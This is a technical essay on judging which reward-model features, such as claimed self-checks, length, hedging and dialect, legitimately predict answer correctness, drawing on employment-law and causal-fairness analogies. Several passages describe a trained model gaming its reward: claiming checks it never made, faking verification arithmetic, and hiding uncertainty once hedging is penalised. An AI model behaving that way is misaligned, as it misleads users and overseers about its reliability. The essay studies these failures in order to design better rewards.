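In a stronger version of the test, a developer recomputes a feature's incremental validity among the answers that optimisation favours, which for best-of-64 means roughly the top 1% or 2% of scores. This requires a lot of data, since even the 128,000 MATH answers in *Whether or Where?* contain only 1,280 in the top 1%. The results also need careful interpretation, because selecting answers by score can make a harmless feature predict errors, as happened with headings among the answers that raters approved.

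The developer can avoid this ambiguity by running the selection twice, with and without the points for the feature, and comparing accuracy. In the original 400-answer example, removing the point for length raises the accuracy of best-of-4 from 69.1% to 70.5%. This comparison measures how the reward for length affects the chosen answers, but it does not cover answers that the model would write only after training.

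To test the effect of optimising a feature, the developer can train two copies of the model, one with the feature's points included in the reward and one without, and have both answer new questions. Recomputing incremental validity on the new answers shows whether the feature is still informative. If every answer now has the feature, its incremental validity can't be calculated, but the developer can still compare the accuracy of the two copies. With enough questions and repeated training runs, this comparison estimates the improvement $I(f)$ from rewarding the feature.

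An experiment that takes fewer resources is to edit answers before any training. The developer randomly assigns unchecked answers to three groups. The first is left unchanged, the second gets an empty sentence claiming a check, and in the third the model checks its work and may revise the answer. Comparing the second group with the first shows how many points the claim alone earns. Comparing the third with the first shows whether checking improves accuracy. Feng and colleagues used a similar method to study failed attempts, cutting them out of reasoning traces. Adding the second group's answers to the original data shows how quickly the feature's incremental validity disappears as empty claims become more common.

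### Features that are costly to fake

One reply is that some features stay informative under optimisation because they are hard to produce without doing the work they indicate. Substituting a solution back into the equation and showing that both sides agree is much harder to fake than the sentence "I have checked this result", because a wrong solution will normally pass only if the arithmetic is also wrong.

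This is a good reason to reward the calculation instead of the claim, but doing so depends on the reward model detecting false arithmetic. Suppose the reward model accepts every genuine calculation and rejects 95% of the fakes, and every wrong answer contains a fake. If the model being trained solves a problem in half of its attempts, 95% of the accepted answers are correct, but this falls to 17% if it solves the problem in 1% of its attempts. On a problem that it never solves, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one accepted fake. Reinforcement learning would then make similar fakes more common, and the reward model might reject fewer than 95% of them.

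Calling a feature hard to fake is also a causal claim. Miller and colleagues discuss earlier work that assumes nearly the opposite: changes that don't improve quality take no effort, and larger improvements take more. They prove that constructing such a cost function from data requires the same causal knowledge as designing a good incentive. A calculation's predictive value in ordinary answers therefore can't establish that it is hard to fake. To test that, a developer has to reward the calculation, search hard for wrong answers that still receive the reward, and check how often the search succeeds on problems the model rarely solves.

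## Whether predicting correctness makes a feature legitimate

Suppose a feature gets through everything so far. The labels are sound, the feature adds to the prediction of correctness under sensible controls, and it still does so after training. The developer must then decide whether the reward model should respond to it. The argument for saying yes has four premises:

1. On checkable tasks, designers want correct answers to score higher than incorrect ones.
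2. The reward model can't always see directly whether an answer is correct.
3. A feature that adds information about correctness helps the reward model rank the answers.
4. Designers would endorse, on reflection, anything that helps the reward model rank answers correctly.

If all four are true, designers would endorse rewarding the feature, which makes it legitimate.

### How much a true indicator is worth

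Designers clearly want correct answers to mathematics problems, and reward models often can't tell whether an answer is correct. But the test needs questions with an answer key, and a developer who has the key can reward correct answers directly. Developers need indicators such as self-checks for similar questions without a key, like an equation that a user has made up. The argument therefore assumes that the feature predicts correctness on those questions about as well as it did on the benchmark.

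Whether a feature helps also depends on how well the reward model can find errors itself. Take the first 400-answer example again (75% correct with a self-check, 40% without), and suppose the reward model also reworks each problem and reaches its own verdict, which is equally reliable with and without a self-check. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it would pick the correct one this often:

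| How often its own verdict is right | Using the verdict alone | Using self-checks to break ties |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% |

The self-check is valuable to a reward model that can't do the mathematics and nearly worthless to one that can.

The size of the reward matters too. A self-check raises the log-odds that a solution is correct by 1.5, while a favourable verdict instead of an unfavourable one raises them by 4.4 if verdicts are right 90% of the time. If the reward model gave self-checks 5 points on this scale, a solution it judged wrong but with a self-check would outrank one it judged right but without a self-check. The first would be correct 25% of the time and the second 86%. So a designer can endorse some credit for self-checks and still object to the amount they get, which the designer can measure by comparing equally scored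 answers. The credit may also have to shrink once the model being trained learns to claim checks it hasn't made.

### Predictive features that designers may refuse to reward

The weakest premise is that designers would endorse any feature that improves the ranking. Designers have other aims as well, and claimed credentials are an easy example. On a health forum, answers that begin "as a physician" may be correct more often than the rest. But a language model that writes those words is lying, and designers can refuse to reward the lie however well the phrase predicts correctness.

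Traces of which model wrote an answer are harder to judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 chat models compare their own answers to mathematics, general-knowledge and programming questions with those of seven other models, one pair at a time. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, they called a model's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong. On the mathematics problems, about 97% of the largest Qwen model's preferences for its own answers were legitimate. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it preferred its own 86% of the time.

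Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is usually the right one. If a judge always chose its own answer, and was right in 95 of 100 such pairs, its legitimate share would be 95% even though it never evaluated the answers. Chen and colleagues call a verdict "legitimate" if it is correct, whatever the reason for it, so the figure doesn't show that authorship is an acceptable reason to prefer an answer.

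The 86% may also overstate the favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds that a judge's uncertainty can look like self-preference. A model that got a problem wrong may misjudge anyone's solution to it, so the paper proposes a comparison with matched pairs that contain none of the judge's own answers. Chen and colleagues found that harmful preferences became much less common on the mathematics and general-knowledge questions when judges reasoned before giving a verdict. This fits the idea that an indicator matters less to a judge that can check the work.

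Fein and colleagues report that reward models favour the phrasing of certain model families, and warn that training can push a model towards that phrasing instead of better answers. A defender of the test can reply that authorship seems to pass it only because the comparison mixes answers from strong and weak models. In a typical training run, all the answers come from one model, so authorship can't help a reward model choose among them, and designers lose nothing by ignoring it.

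Dialect is a harder case for the view that predicting correctness makes a feature legitimate. Suppose a model answers users in their regional dialect. Because it had less training text in the dialect, it answers 70% of questions correctly in dialect and 80% of the same questions correctly in standard English. This difference doesn't come from faking, and it remains after every control for style. Rewarding standard English would raise average accuracy, but partly by teaching the model to stop answering people in their own dialect. Designers might therefore refuse to reward standard English and collect more training text in the dialect instead.

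The defender can accept this and claim only that a pass gives designers a reason to reward a feature, which other reasons can outweigh. Refusing to reward the feature also loses accuracy, and the test helps to show how much. Someone asking about a drug dose may care more about ten extra points of accuracy than about dialect. Critics answer that some aims can't be weighed against accuracy in this way. A designer who thinks the reward model must treat dialects equally will not give that up for ten points or twenty, and may say that the person asking about the dose should choose the language.

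### Job-relatedness in employment law

A similar question has come up in American employment law about hiring requirements. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly confined Black workers at one plant to the lowest-paid department. From 1955 it required a high school diploma for the other departments. In 1965, on the day the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

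The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind Duke Power's diploma and test requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because it had never shown that either requirement was related to job performance. A vice-president testified that the company had expected the requirements to improve the workforce in general, but nobody had studied whether they did. Between July 1965 and November 1966, white employees without diplomas were promoted at nearly the same rate as white employees overall. This is a rough check of predictive validity with promotion as the label, and it shows that the diploma had little predictive value.

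Promotion is an imperfect label because it reflects the employer's judgment, so a feature can predict promotion very well without predicting good work. The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that a résumé scanner Amazon later abandoned favoured men for technical jobs, partly because it compared applicants with the company's mostly male workforce.

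The U.S. Code now requires a person who challenges an employment practice to show first that it causes a disparity by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer who shows this can still lose by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative that the challenger has identified. Business necessity is not a defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. The statute allows religion, sex or national origin, but not race, to count as a genuine job qualification in certain cases.

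Under this rule, an employer whose requirement causes a disparity needs evidence that the requirement is related to the job, but that evidence may not be enough. A developer who rewards standard English could likewise be asked to use an alternative, such as training the reward model to check facts. But the comparison is limited because Duke Power endorsed its own requirements, and the law overruled it to protect other people. Legitimacy, as defined here, depends on what the designers would endorse, so it protects dialect speakers only if the designers care about them.

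The law also shows that people who agree that evidence matters can disagree about who must supply it. *Griggs* put the burden on the employer. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion of June 2026 requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". The opinion presumes that aptitude tests and diploma requirements are job-related, so Duke Power would start with the presumption in its favour. The opinion is not law, and National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that the stages in the statute still apply.

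### Acceptable and unacceptable paths

Researchers who work on fair algorithms study how an attribute affects a decision. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use the example of Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable if we accept its influence on admission as non-discriminatory. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute affects it along a causal path that no resolving variable blocks.

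If answers in dialect get lower scores only because they show less working, a designer who accepts shown working as a resolving variable will see nothing wrong. Another designer may object that the model shows less working in dialect because of the same lack of training text. The two can agree on every measurement and on the full causal explanation, and still disagree about which influences are acceptable.

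Even when people agree on which variables are resolving, observational data may not show whether a predictor discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of attribute, features and labels can generally determine whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Two causal arrangements can produce identical data even though the attribute has an unacceptable influence in only one of them. Incremental validity is a criterion of this kind. The proof relies on cases where variables are independent although the causal diagram does not require it, for example because two effects cancel exactly. Ruling these cases out would make some conclusions possible, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cases arise naturally when people design predictors.

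Their work also shows that leaving a feature out of a score may not remove its influence. Let $P$ be 1 for an answer in dialect and 0 otherwise, and let $X$ be an automatic clarity rating that changes by $\beta$ when someone rewrites the same content in dialect. If the reward is

$$R=\lambda_P P+\lambda_X X,$$

then the rewrite changes the reward by $\lambda_P+\lambda_X\beta$. Suppose it lowers the clarity rating by two points, and each point of clarity earns half a point of reward. An answer in dialect then loses one point even if the reward model ignores dialect as such ($\lambda_P=0$). To cancel the effect, the designer would have to add a point for dialect.

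U.S. federal law forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race, so an employer with a faulty test has to change the test itself. A reward-model designer can either adjust the scores from a faulty clarity rating or improve the rating, but improving it also helps with any other use of that rating.

A feature may also predict errors only because it marks a group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes Prince and Schwarcz's definition, under which proxy discrimination occurs when a feature's predictive power comes from its association with a protected characteristic. If a regional greeting predicts wrong answers only because it marks dialect, penalizing the greeting in effect penalizes dialect. But *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistics, causes and intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly right.

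### Features that designers want for themselves

The converse argument is that a feature is illegitimate if it adds nothing to the prediction of correctness. This requires a stronger premise than any in the original argument, namely that designers want the reward model to respond only to things that help it find correct answers. That premise is false for most chatbots. Designers usually prefer the more readable of two correct solutions, and they may want a courteous answer even if courtesy doesn't help predict whether the mathematics is right.

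For some features, following the correctness label would do harm. A question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous can have a correct answer. On a set of such questions, the checker would mark every refusal wrong, so refusing would predict error perfectly. A designer who wants the model to refuse these questions has to ignore the label.

Honest hedging also predicts errors, because a model that hedges when it is unsure is more likely to be wrong in those cases. Suppose 50% of a language model's hedged answers are correct, compared with 80% of its plain ones. If the reward model penalises hedging, the language model may learn to state its doubtful answers plainly. It would give as many correct answers as before, but users could no longer tell which ones it was unsure about.

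A better reward depends on both the stated confidence and the result. If the model states a probability $p$ of being correct, and $y$ is the correctness label, the developer can use the score

$$1-(y-p)^2.$$

For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stating 50% gives an average score of 0.75, while stating 80% gives only 0.66. Admitting doubt raises the score when the answer is wrong and lowers it when the answer is right. Fein and colleagues would endorse the same order, in which a hedge makes a correct answer slightly worse and a wrong answer better. A fixed number of points for hedging can't do both, so a single coefficient for hedging can't show whether a reward model treats it properly.

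### Deciding that a feature is only a proxy

A defender of the converse can limit it to proxy features, which designers value only because they indicate something else. The defender may say that the test then applies to length but not to courtesy. To tell the two apart, a designer can imagine two answers that are equally correct, complete and clear, and ask whether the longer one is better. Most designers would say no, which makes length a proxy. If the answers differed in courtesy instead, many would still prefer the polite one.

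The thought experiment gives less definite results for features with several uses. Shown working is valuable in itself in a tutoring product, because pupils learn from it even when the answer is certainly right, but it is mostly a proxy for correctness in an accounting tool whose user needs only the total of an invoice. Headings may both help readers and indicate an orderly solution. If they do, a failed test counts only against the part of their reward that designers intended for correctness.

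Limiting the converse to proxies also makes it easy to excuse a feature that fails the test. If length fails, someone who likes long answers can claim to have valued length for itself all along. Designers can guard against this by classifying features as proxies or as valuable in themselves before seeing the results, and by asking for evidence that a feature serves its other purpose. If headings are meant to help readers, an experiment can measure whether people find information faster with them, using the same statistics with reading time in place of correctness. Many features that seem valuable in themselves may turn out to be proxies for something else measurable.

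Researchers who correct reward models don't always take these steps. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* selects five style features because earlier work, or its own experiments, had shown that models exploit them. This is evidence that models are sensitive to the features, but it doesn't establish whether any of them deserves some weight. *RewardExplainer* includes polished or prestigious language among the suspected faults it retrains reward models to resist. The retrained models did better on two tests of bias and largely kept their general ability on a third. But a model that does well on a bias test agrees with the test's builders about what counts as bias, and designers who value polished prose might disagree with those builders.

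### Disagreement among designers

Machine-learning researchers already give different reasons for rejecting a correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on correlations that models should not use. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but only 12 of the papers used a causal definition. The others gave one or more of these reasons:

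| Complaint about the correlation | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 |
| A person would not use it | 53 |

A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, so it helped predict how common the disease was at each one. On X-rays from these hospitals, the token could pass a test of incremental validity. It would probably fail on X-rays from a fourth hospital, which would settle whether it works on new data. But more predictive tests couldn't settle whether a diagnosis should depend on something other than the patient's lungs.

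Even the complaint about new data requires designers to decide which settings matter, because no correlation holds in every possible setting. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that developers and intended users, whose interests differ, should both help define such tests. For reward models, that could mean asking speakers of a dialect which questions and kinds of answer to include.

The test is still useful when designers disagree about a feature. Two designers may argue about whether to reward headings because one thinks they indicate careful work and the other doesn't, and the test can resolve that. If they agree about what headings predict but still disagree about rewarding them, they know that their dispute is about aims. They could then build separate reward models for different products, or let users choose a style.

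### What a pass or a fail establishes

A result on checkable tasks can change who has to give further reasons, but the change depends on why designers care about the feature:

| Why designers care about the feature | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only as a sign of correctness, such as a claimed self-check | A critic has to show that the reward is too large, easy to exploit, replaceable or unacceptable on other grounds | A defender has to name another purpose and give evidence for it |
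| For itself, such as courtesy | The feature has a second use | The original reason still stands |
| As something to exclude, such as a false credential | The exclusion stands but may cost some accuracy | The exclusion costs no accuracy on these tasks |

When a feature has more than one use, the test result shifts the burden of proof only for the part of the reward that designers justify by correctness.

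Failing the test shifts the burden of proof only if the confidence interval rules out a gain large enough to matter. Otherwise the developer has to choose a default, as the courts and the Justice Department have had to do for employment tests. A cautious developer might remove the reward for a claimed self-check, which is easy to fake, but keep the reward for a worked calculation until it has better data.

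## How far results on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones

Suppose a developer finds that length does not improve predictions of correctness on mathematics problems, and removes its influence from the reward model. The same reward model also scores travel advice, short stories and letters, where nobody has tested length. Removing length's influence on those scores is right only if the mathematics result also holds for tasks without an answer key.

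Testing features on checkable tasks assumes that a verdict on a single feature carries over to open-ended ones. For example, if length deserves no reward in a proof, it deserves none in a letter. The test does not depend on two other claims that are easily confused with this one: that reward models that recognise correct answers are also good judges of open-ended ones, and that a language model that improves at checkable tasks through training also improves at conversation. Researchers have gathered evidence about those two claims, but no published study appears to have measured a feature's incremental validity on both checkable and open-ended tasks.

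### Reward models that recognise correct answers

Frick and colleagues tested what their benchmark of labelled answers predicts. Nine reward models each scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top-scored answer to every prompt with another answer chosen at random, and trained a copy of Llama to prefer the top-scored one. They put the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes.

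| Reward model used in training | Correct answer preferred (average of five benchmarks) | Arena score | Arena score adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (Llama before the training) | | 1178 | 1177 |
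| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | 1170 |

The nine copies differ little in popularity. The best leads the worst by 44 Arena points, which means winning about 56% of the votes against it. Reward models that recognised correct answers more often tended to produce better-liked chatbots. The correlation between accuracy and Arena score is about 0.60, but with only nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9.

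A reward model's accuracy at predicting people's votes was a better guide to the final evaluation than its accuracy at recognising correct answers. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark overall, although an interval for that figure would also be wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The comparison favoured the votes because they came from Chatbot Arena, which also supplied the final evaluation and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts.

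Some of that advantage may have come from a shared taste in style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with vote accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness did not change. (In the table, the correlation is 0.58 after the adjustment.) This modestly favours correctness labels, which predict popularity less well but whose predictions don't seem to depend on a liking for long or heavily formatted answers.

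*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) allows a larger comparison. It lists the results of 17 reward models on both halves of Frick and colleagues' collection, the human votes and the correctness labels. The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.93 across all 17 models, but 0.63 without three that scored badly. Those three scored badly because Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained some models on reversed preferences. One of them agreed with only 36% of the votes and 40% of the correctness labels. The votes also don't cover only open-ended tasks, since 16% of them are on mathematics prompts.

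A reward model that does well on both halves may still be a poor choice for training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model whose average score on nine tasks was initially 54.1. The three reward models with the highest correctness scores in this group, between 63.7% and 64.6%, came from a different model family than the language model, and training with them raised its average to between 54.5 and 56.4. Nine reward models from the language model's own family, trained on suitable prompts, raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, although they were worse at recognising correct answers.

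A reward model's ability to recognise correct answers is a reasonable sign that it will judge other answers well, but it is not strong enough to replace a test on open-ended tasks. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results on its weakest categories of prompt predicted popularity better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model.

### Why these correlations say little about one feature

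Suppose three reward models prefer the better of two proofs 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the better of two letters 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. The two sets of results correlate perfectly. Suppose also that all three models give the same bonus for length, and that removing it would lower each model's accuracy on proofs by three percentage points and raise its accuracy on letters by five. The correlation would still be perfect, because accuracy on each task would change by the same amount for all three models.

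A developer who saw only the correlation could not tell that length should be rewarded in proofs but not in letters. A correlation across reward models reflects how the models differ, and these three differ in general ability, not in how they treat length. A larger model with better training data will probably score both proofs and letters more accurately, which produces a high correlation regardless of how useful any single feature is.

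Conversely, a feature such as shown working could be worth exactly the same in mathematics and in letter writing even if reward models rank differently on the two tasks. The rankings may differ because one model is strong in mathematics and another was trained on many letters.

### Training on mathematics and training on chat

Training on checkable tasks usually relies on a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the answer key, while training for conversation relies on a reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), Yin, Fu and colleagues tested whether the gains from each kind of training carry over to the other kind of task. Earlier comparisons had changed the prompts and the reward source together, so Yin, Fu and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics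 problems, questions with known answers from the web (mostly on science and technology), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had no access to the answer keys.

They measured mathematical ability with 500 problems from MATH. For conversation they used two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, on which a language model judges whether an answer is better than one by an older GPT-4 model. These are the main results, in percent:

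| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH problems | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
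| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All six trained copies scored within about two points of each other in mathematics, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%. Gains from training on mathematics carried over only partly to chat, whereas gains from training on chat carried over almost completely to mathematics, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics.

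Training on mathematics with a verifier may improve conversation less than it appears to. Qwen3-4B-Base had no prior training as an assistant, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit. After the mathematics training, only 3% did, so some of the rise in its score from 4.3% to 29.9% may come from learning to finish an answer. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%.

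The advantage of chat training held up in several checks. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. On Arena-Hard, the chat-trained copy scored 77.0% after adjustment for length and formatting, compared with 62.8% for the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores, but the chat-trained copy still led on AlpacaEval 2 with 21.9%, compared with 8.9% and 11.4% for the two verifier-trained copies. However, both judges are language models and may favor some of the same qualities in a response as a reward model trained on people's preferences, so human experts might see a smaller difference.

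These results reflect everything a model learns in training, including knowledge, reasoning, tone and format, so they don't measure the value of any single feature. But answer length hints that features can behave differently in the two settings. Training with the reward model on chat prompts lengthened the typical AlpacaEval answer from 668 to 729 tokens, while training with the same reward model on mathematics prompts shortened it to 400. On the MATH problems, all the trained copies wrote answers of roughly the original length, so the mathematics answers alone would hardly have shown any change. The reward model may score length more favourably in chat than in mathematics, or the copies may have learned from chat prompts how long chat answers tend to be.

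### What has to stay the same

In the early 2010s, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal theory, called transportability, of when a finding from one setting holds in another. They draw one causal diagram for both settings and mark every variable that is generated differently in the new one. In their best-known example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where the age distribution is different. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the researchers can reweight the effects measured in Los Angeles to match New York's ages, without running a second trial.

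The same idea applies to a feature $F$ and a set of controls $C$:

$$P^*(Y=1\mid F)=\sum_c P(Y=1\mid F,c)\,P^*(c\mid F)$$

Here $Y$ is the label and the star marks the new tasks. The developer weights the success rate for each combination of features and controls on the old tasks by how often that combination occurs in the new answers. The developer must measure the features of the new answers but doesn't need labels for them. The result is valid only if answers with the same features and controls are equally likely to be good on the old and new tasks.

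In the first example with 400 answers, long answers were correct 14 percentage points more often than short ones because more of them contained a self-check. Suppose that on some new tasks, 30% of both long and short answers contain one. If answers with a self-check are still correct 75% of the time and those without one 40% of the time, both long and short answers are correct 50.5% of the time, so length alone no longer predicts correctness. On both the old and new tasks, length adds nothing once we know whether an answer contains a self-check. Incremental validity is therefore more likely to carry over than plain predictive validity, provided that the controls include whatever differs between the settings.

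The gain in R-squared from a feature can change between tasks even if the feature's effect on the success rate does not. In the original answers, 40% of which had a self-check, the self-check accounted for an R-squared of 0.118. If only 5% of the new answers have one, the R-squared falls to 0.024, even though the difference in success rate is still 35 percentage points. Coefficients or differences in success rate are therefore better than gains in R-squared for comparing two kinds of task.

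The formula does not work when the mark in the diagram falls on the label itself, because the same features then lead to good answers at different rates in the new tasks. Those rates cannot be calculated by averaging old results, so the developer has to collect labels from the new tasks. This is usually the case with open-ended tasks, because the label changes from "correct" to "good". A verdict on a feature carries over without new labels only if the feature means the same thing and relates to quality in the same way in both kinds of task, and quality consists of the same things in both.

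### A proof, a factual answer and a letter of condolence

Three common features show how these conditions can fail. The table gives plausible meanings for each of them, not measurements.

| | Proof | Factual answer | Letter of condolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Covers every case, or shows that the argument lost its way | Adds context, but also more statements that could be wrong | Shows care up to a point, then burdens the reader |
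| Hedging | Marks a step that the writer has not proved | Warns the reader of a real doubt | Shows tact |
| Lists | Keep the cases apart | Suit a question with several answers | Seem cold |

A program that counts hedging phrases such as "perhaps" and "I can't imagine" gives results that don't carry over, because the phrases mean different things in different texts. In a proof, "perhaps this holds for all n" marks a gap. In a factual answer, "perhaps 1869" helps the reader judge how far to trust the date. In a letter of sympathy, "I can't imagine what this week has been like for you" expresses no doubt about any fact. If hedging predicts errors in proofs, that is no reason to penalise this sentence. A developer could discover the problem just by reading some of the letters in which the program found these phrases.

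A list is still a list in a letter, so its meaning is not the issue. What changes is how it affects the reader, and how much that matters. Suppose quality is a weighted average of accuracy and tone, where accuracy has weight $w$. Suppose also that setting out an answer as a list always improves its accuracy by 4 points and worsens its tone by 10. The change in quality is

$$4w-10(1-w).$$

In a factual answer where accuracy has a weight of 0.9, the list raises quality by 2.6 points. In a letter where accuracy has a weight of 0.2, it lowers quality by 7.2 points. The sign changes at a weight of about 0.71. The list has the same effects on accuracy and tone in both texts, so the reversal comes entirely from how much each counts toward quality.

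Length is the hardest of the three features to judge. In a proof, it is probably only a proxy for something else, such as shown working. But the reader of a condolence letter may want a few more sentences about the person who died, so a failed test on proofs is no reason to penalise length there.

Results on checkable tasks will probably carry over best to open-ended answers that consist mostly of facts. Many details in travel advice or an explanation of a tax rule can be right or wrong, so a feature that predicts mistakes in answers to factual questions has a fair chance of predicting them there too. The results apply much less to a short story, because fewer of its details can be right or wrong.

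### The dispute over personnel tests

Personnel psychologists argued for decades about a similar problem. Until the 1970s, many believed that the validity of an employment test depended on the particular job and firm. They thought a test might predict clerks' performance at one insurance company but not at another, so each employer needed its own study. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of the variation in validity was an artefact of how researchers had done the studies.

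Small samples were a large part of the explanation. Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.25 with performance at every firm, and each firm studies 70 employees. By chance alone, 95% of the firms will find correlations between about 0.03 and 0.47. Some will conclude that the test is excellent and others that it is worthless. Supervisors' ratings of performance are also unreliable. In addition, firms hire mostly people with high scores, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores. This lowers the correlation, just as the rarity of self-checks lowered the R-squared in the example above.

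Researchers can correct for a restricted range if they know how severe it is. When employees' scores vary two-thirds as much as applicants' scores, for example, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. But the correction relies on an assumption about how much applicants' scores vary. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, where there was often little restriction to correct. They estimated the validity of these tests at 0.31, below their estimate of 0.42 for structured interviews.

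If length has a coefficient of 0.2 in algebra and −0.1 in geometry, the difference may be noise, and it would be premature for a developer to conclude that they need to judge length separately for every kind of task. But an average over many studies can be badly wrong if it depends on corrections that don't suit those studies.

The psychologists could also estimate how much validity really varied, because they were combining hundreds of studies that had each measured how well people did their jobs. A developer with only answer keys has no measurements from letters or stories, and so cannot estimate how much validity varies between these and mathematics.

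### Upvoted stories and tailored styles

The closest thing to evidence on single features is research on open-ended answers that was not designed to test transfer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) pairs stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. In each pair, one story had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later. *LitBench* uses the same sparse-autoencoder method as *What's In My Human Feedback?* to find features that distinguish the more upvoted stories. A simple model based on these features picked the more upvoted story in 61.2% of new pairs. The features with the most weight included introspection, emotional resonance and shifts in tone.

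The researchers also read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke. Some of the losing stories had grammatical errors or an incoherent plot, but most did not. If upvotes reflect quality, avoiding mistakes is only a small part of what makes a story good, whereas it is nearly all of what makes a mathematics answer good.

Length is associated with opposite outcomes in two of the datasets. Before the researchers balanced the story pairs, the longer story won in 65% of them. On the programming questions in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the longer program was usually wrong. This suggests that the sign of length's effect reverses but doesn't establish it, because upvotes only record what readers liked and neither comparison controls for other features. For example, longer stories might have won because they contained more introspection.

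*LitBench* also suggests that a reward model's accuracy may not carry over between kinds of text that seem very similar. Its best reward model matched readers' preferences on 78% of the test pairs, which were stories written by people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and online workers compared the stories that this reward model ranked best and worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, even though the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than an ordinary pair. The readers and the stories were both different, so it's not clear which change mattered more.

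Even within one kind of task, the right style can depend on the request. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to the same question that differed in formality, length, technicality and other aspects of style. They had a model write a new request to suit each answer. For a question about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse, very formal answer went with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty, wordy one went with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

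Since each of the four answers is the best one for exactly one request, no style is better on average. A reward model that scored length or formality the same way for every request would always choose the same answer and be right 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested was right 49.27% of the time. Averaged over all the requests, length would predict nothing here, although the wrong length can make an answer unsuitable. Developers could therefore include the type of request in the test and let a feature's coefficient depend on it, for example by estimating the effect of length separately for requests that ask for detail and requests that ask for brevity.

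### Holding out a checkable domain

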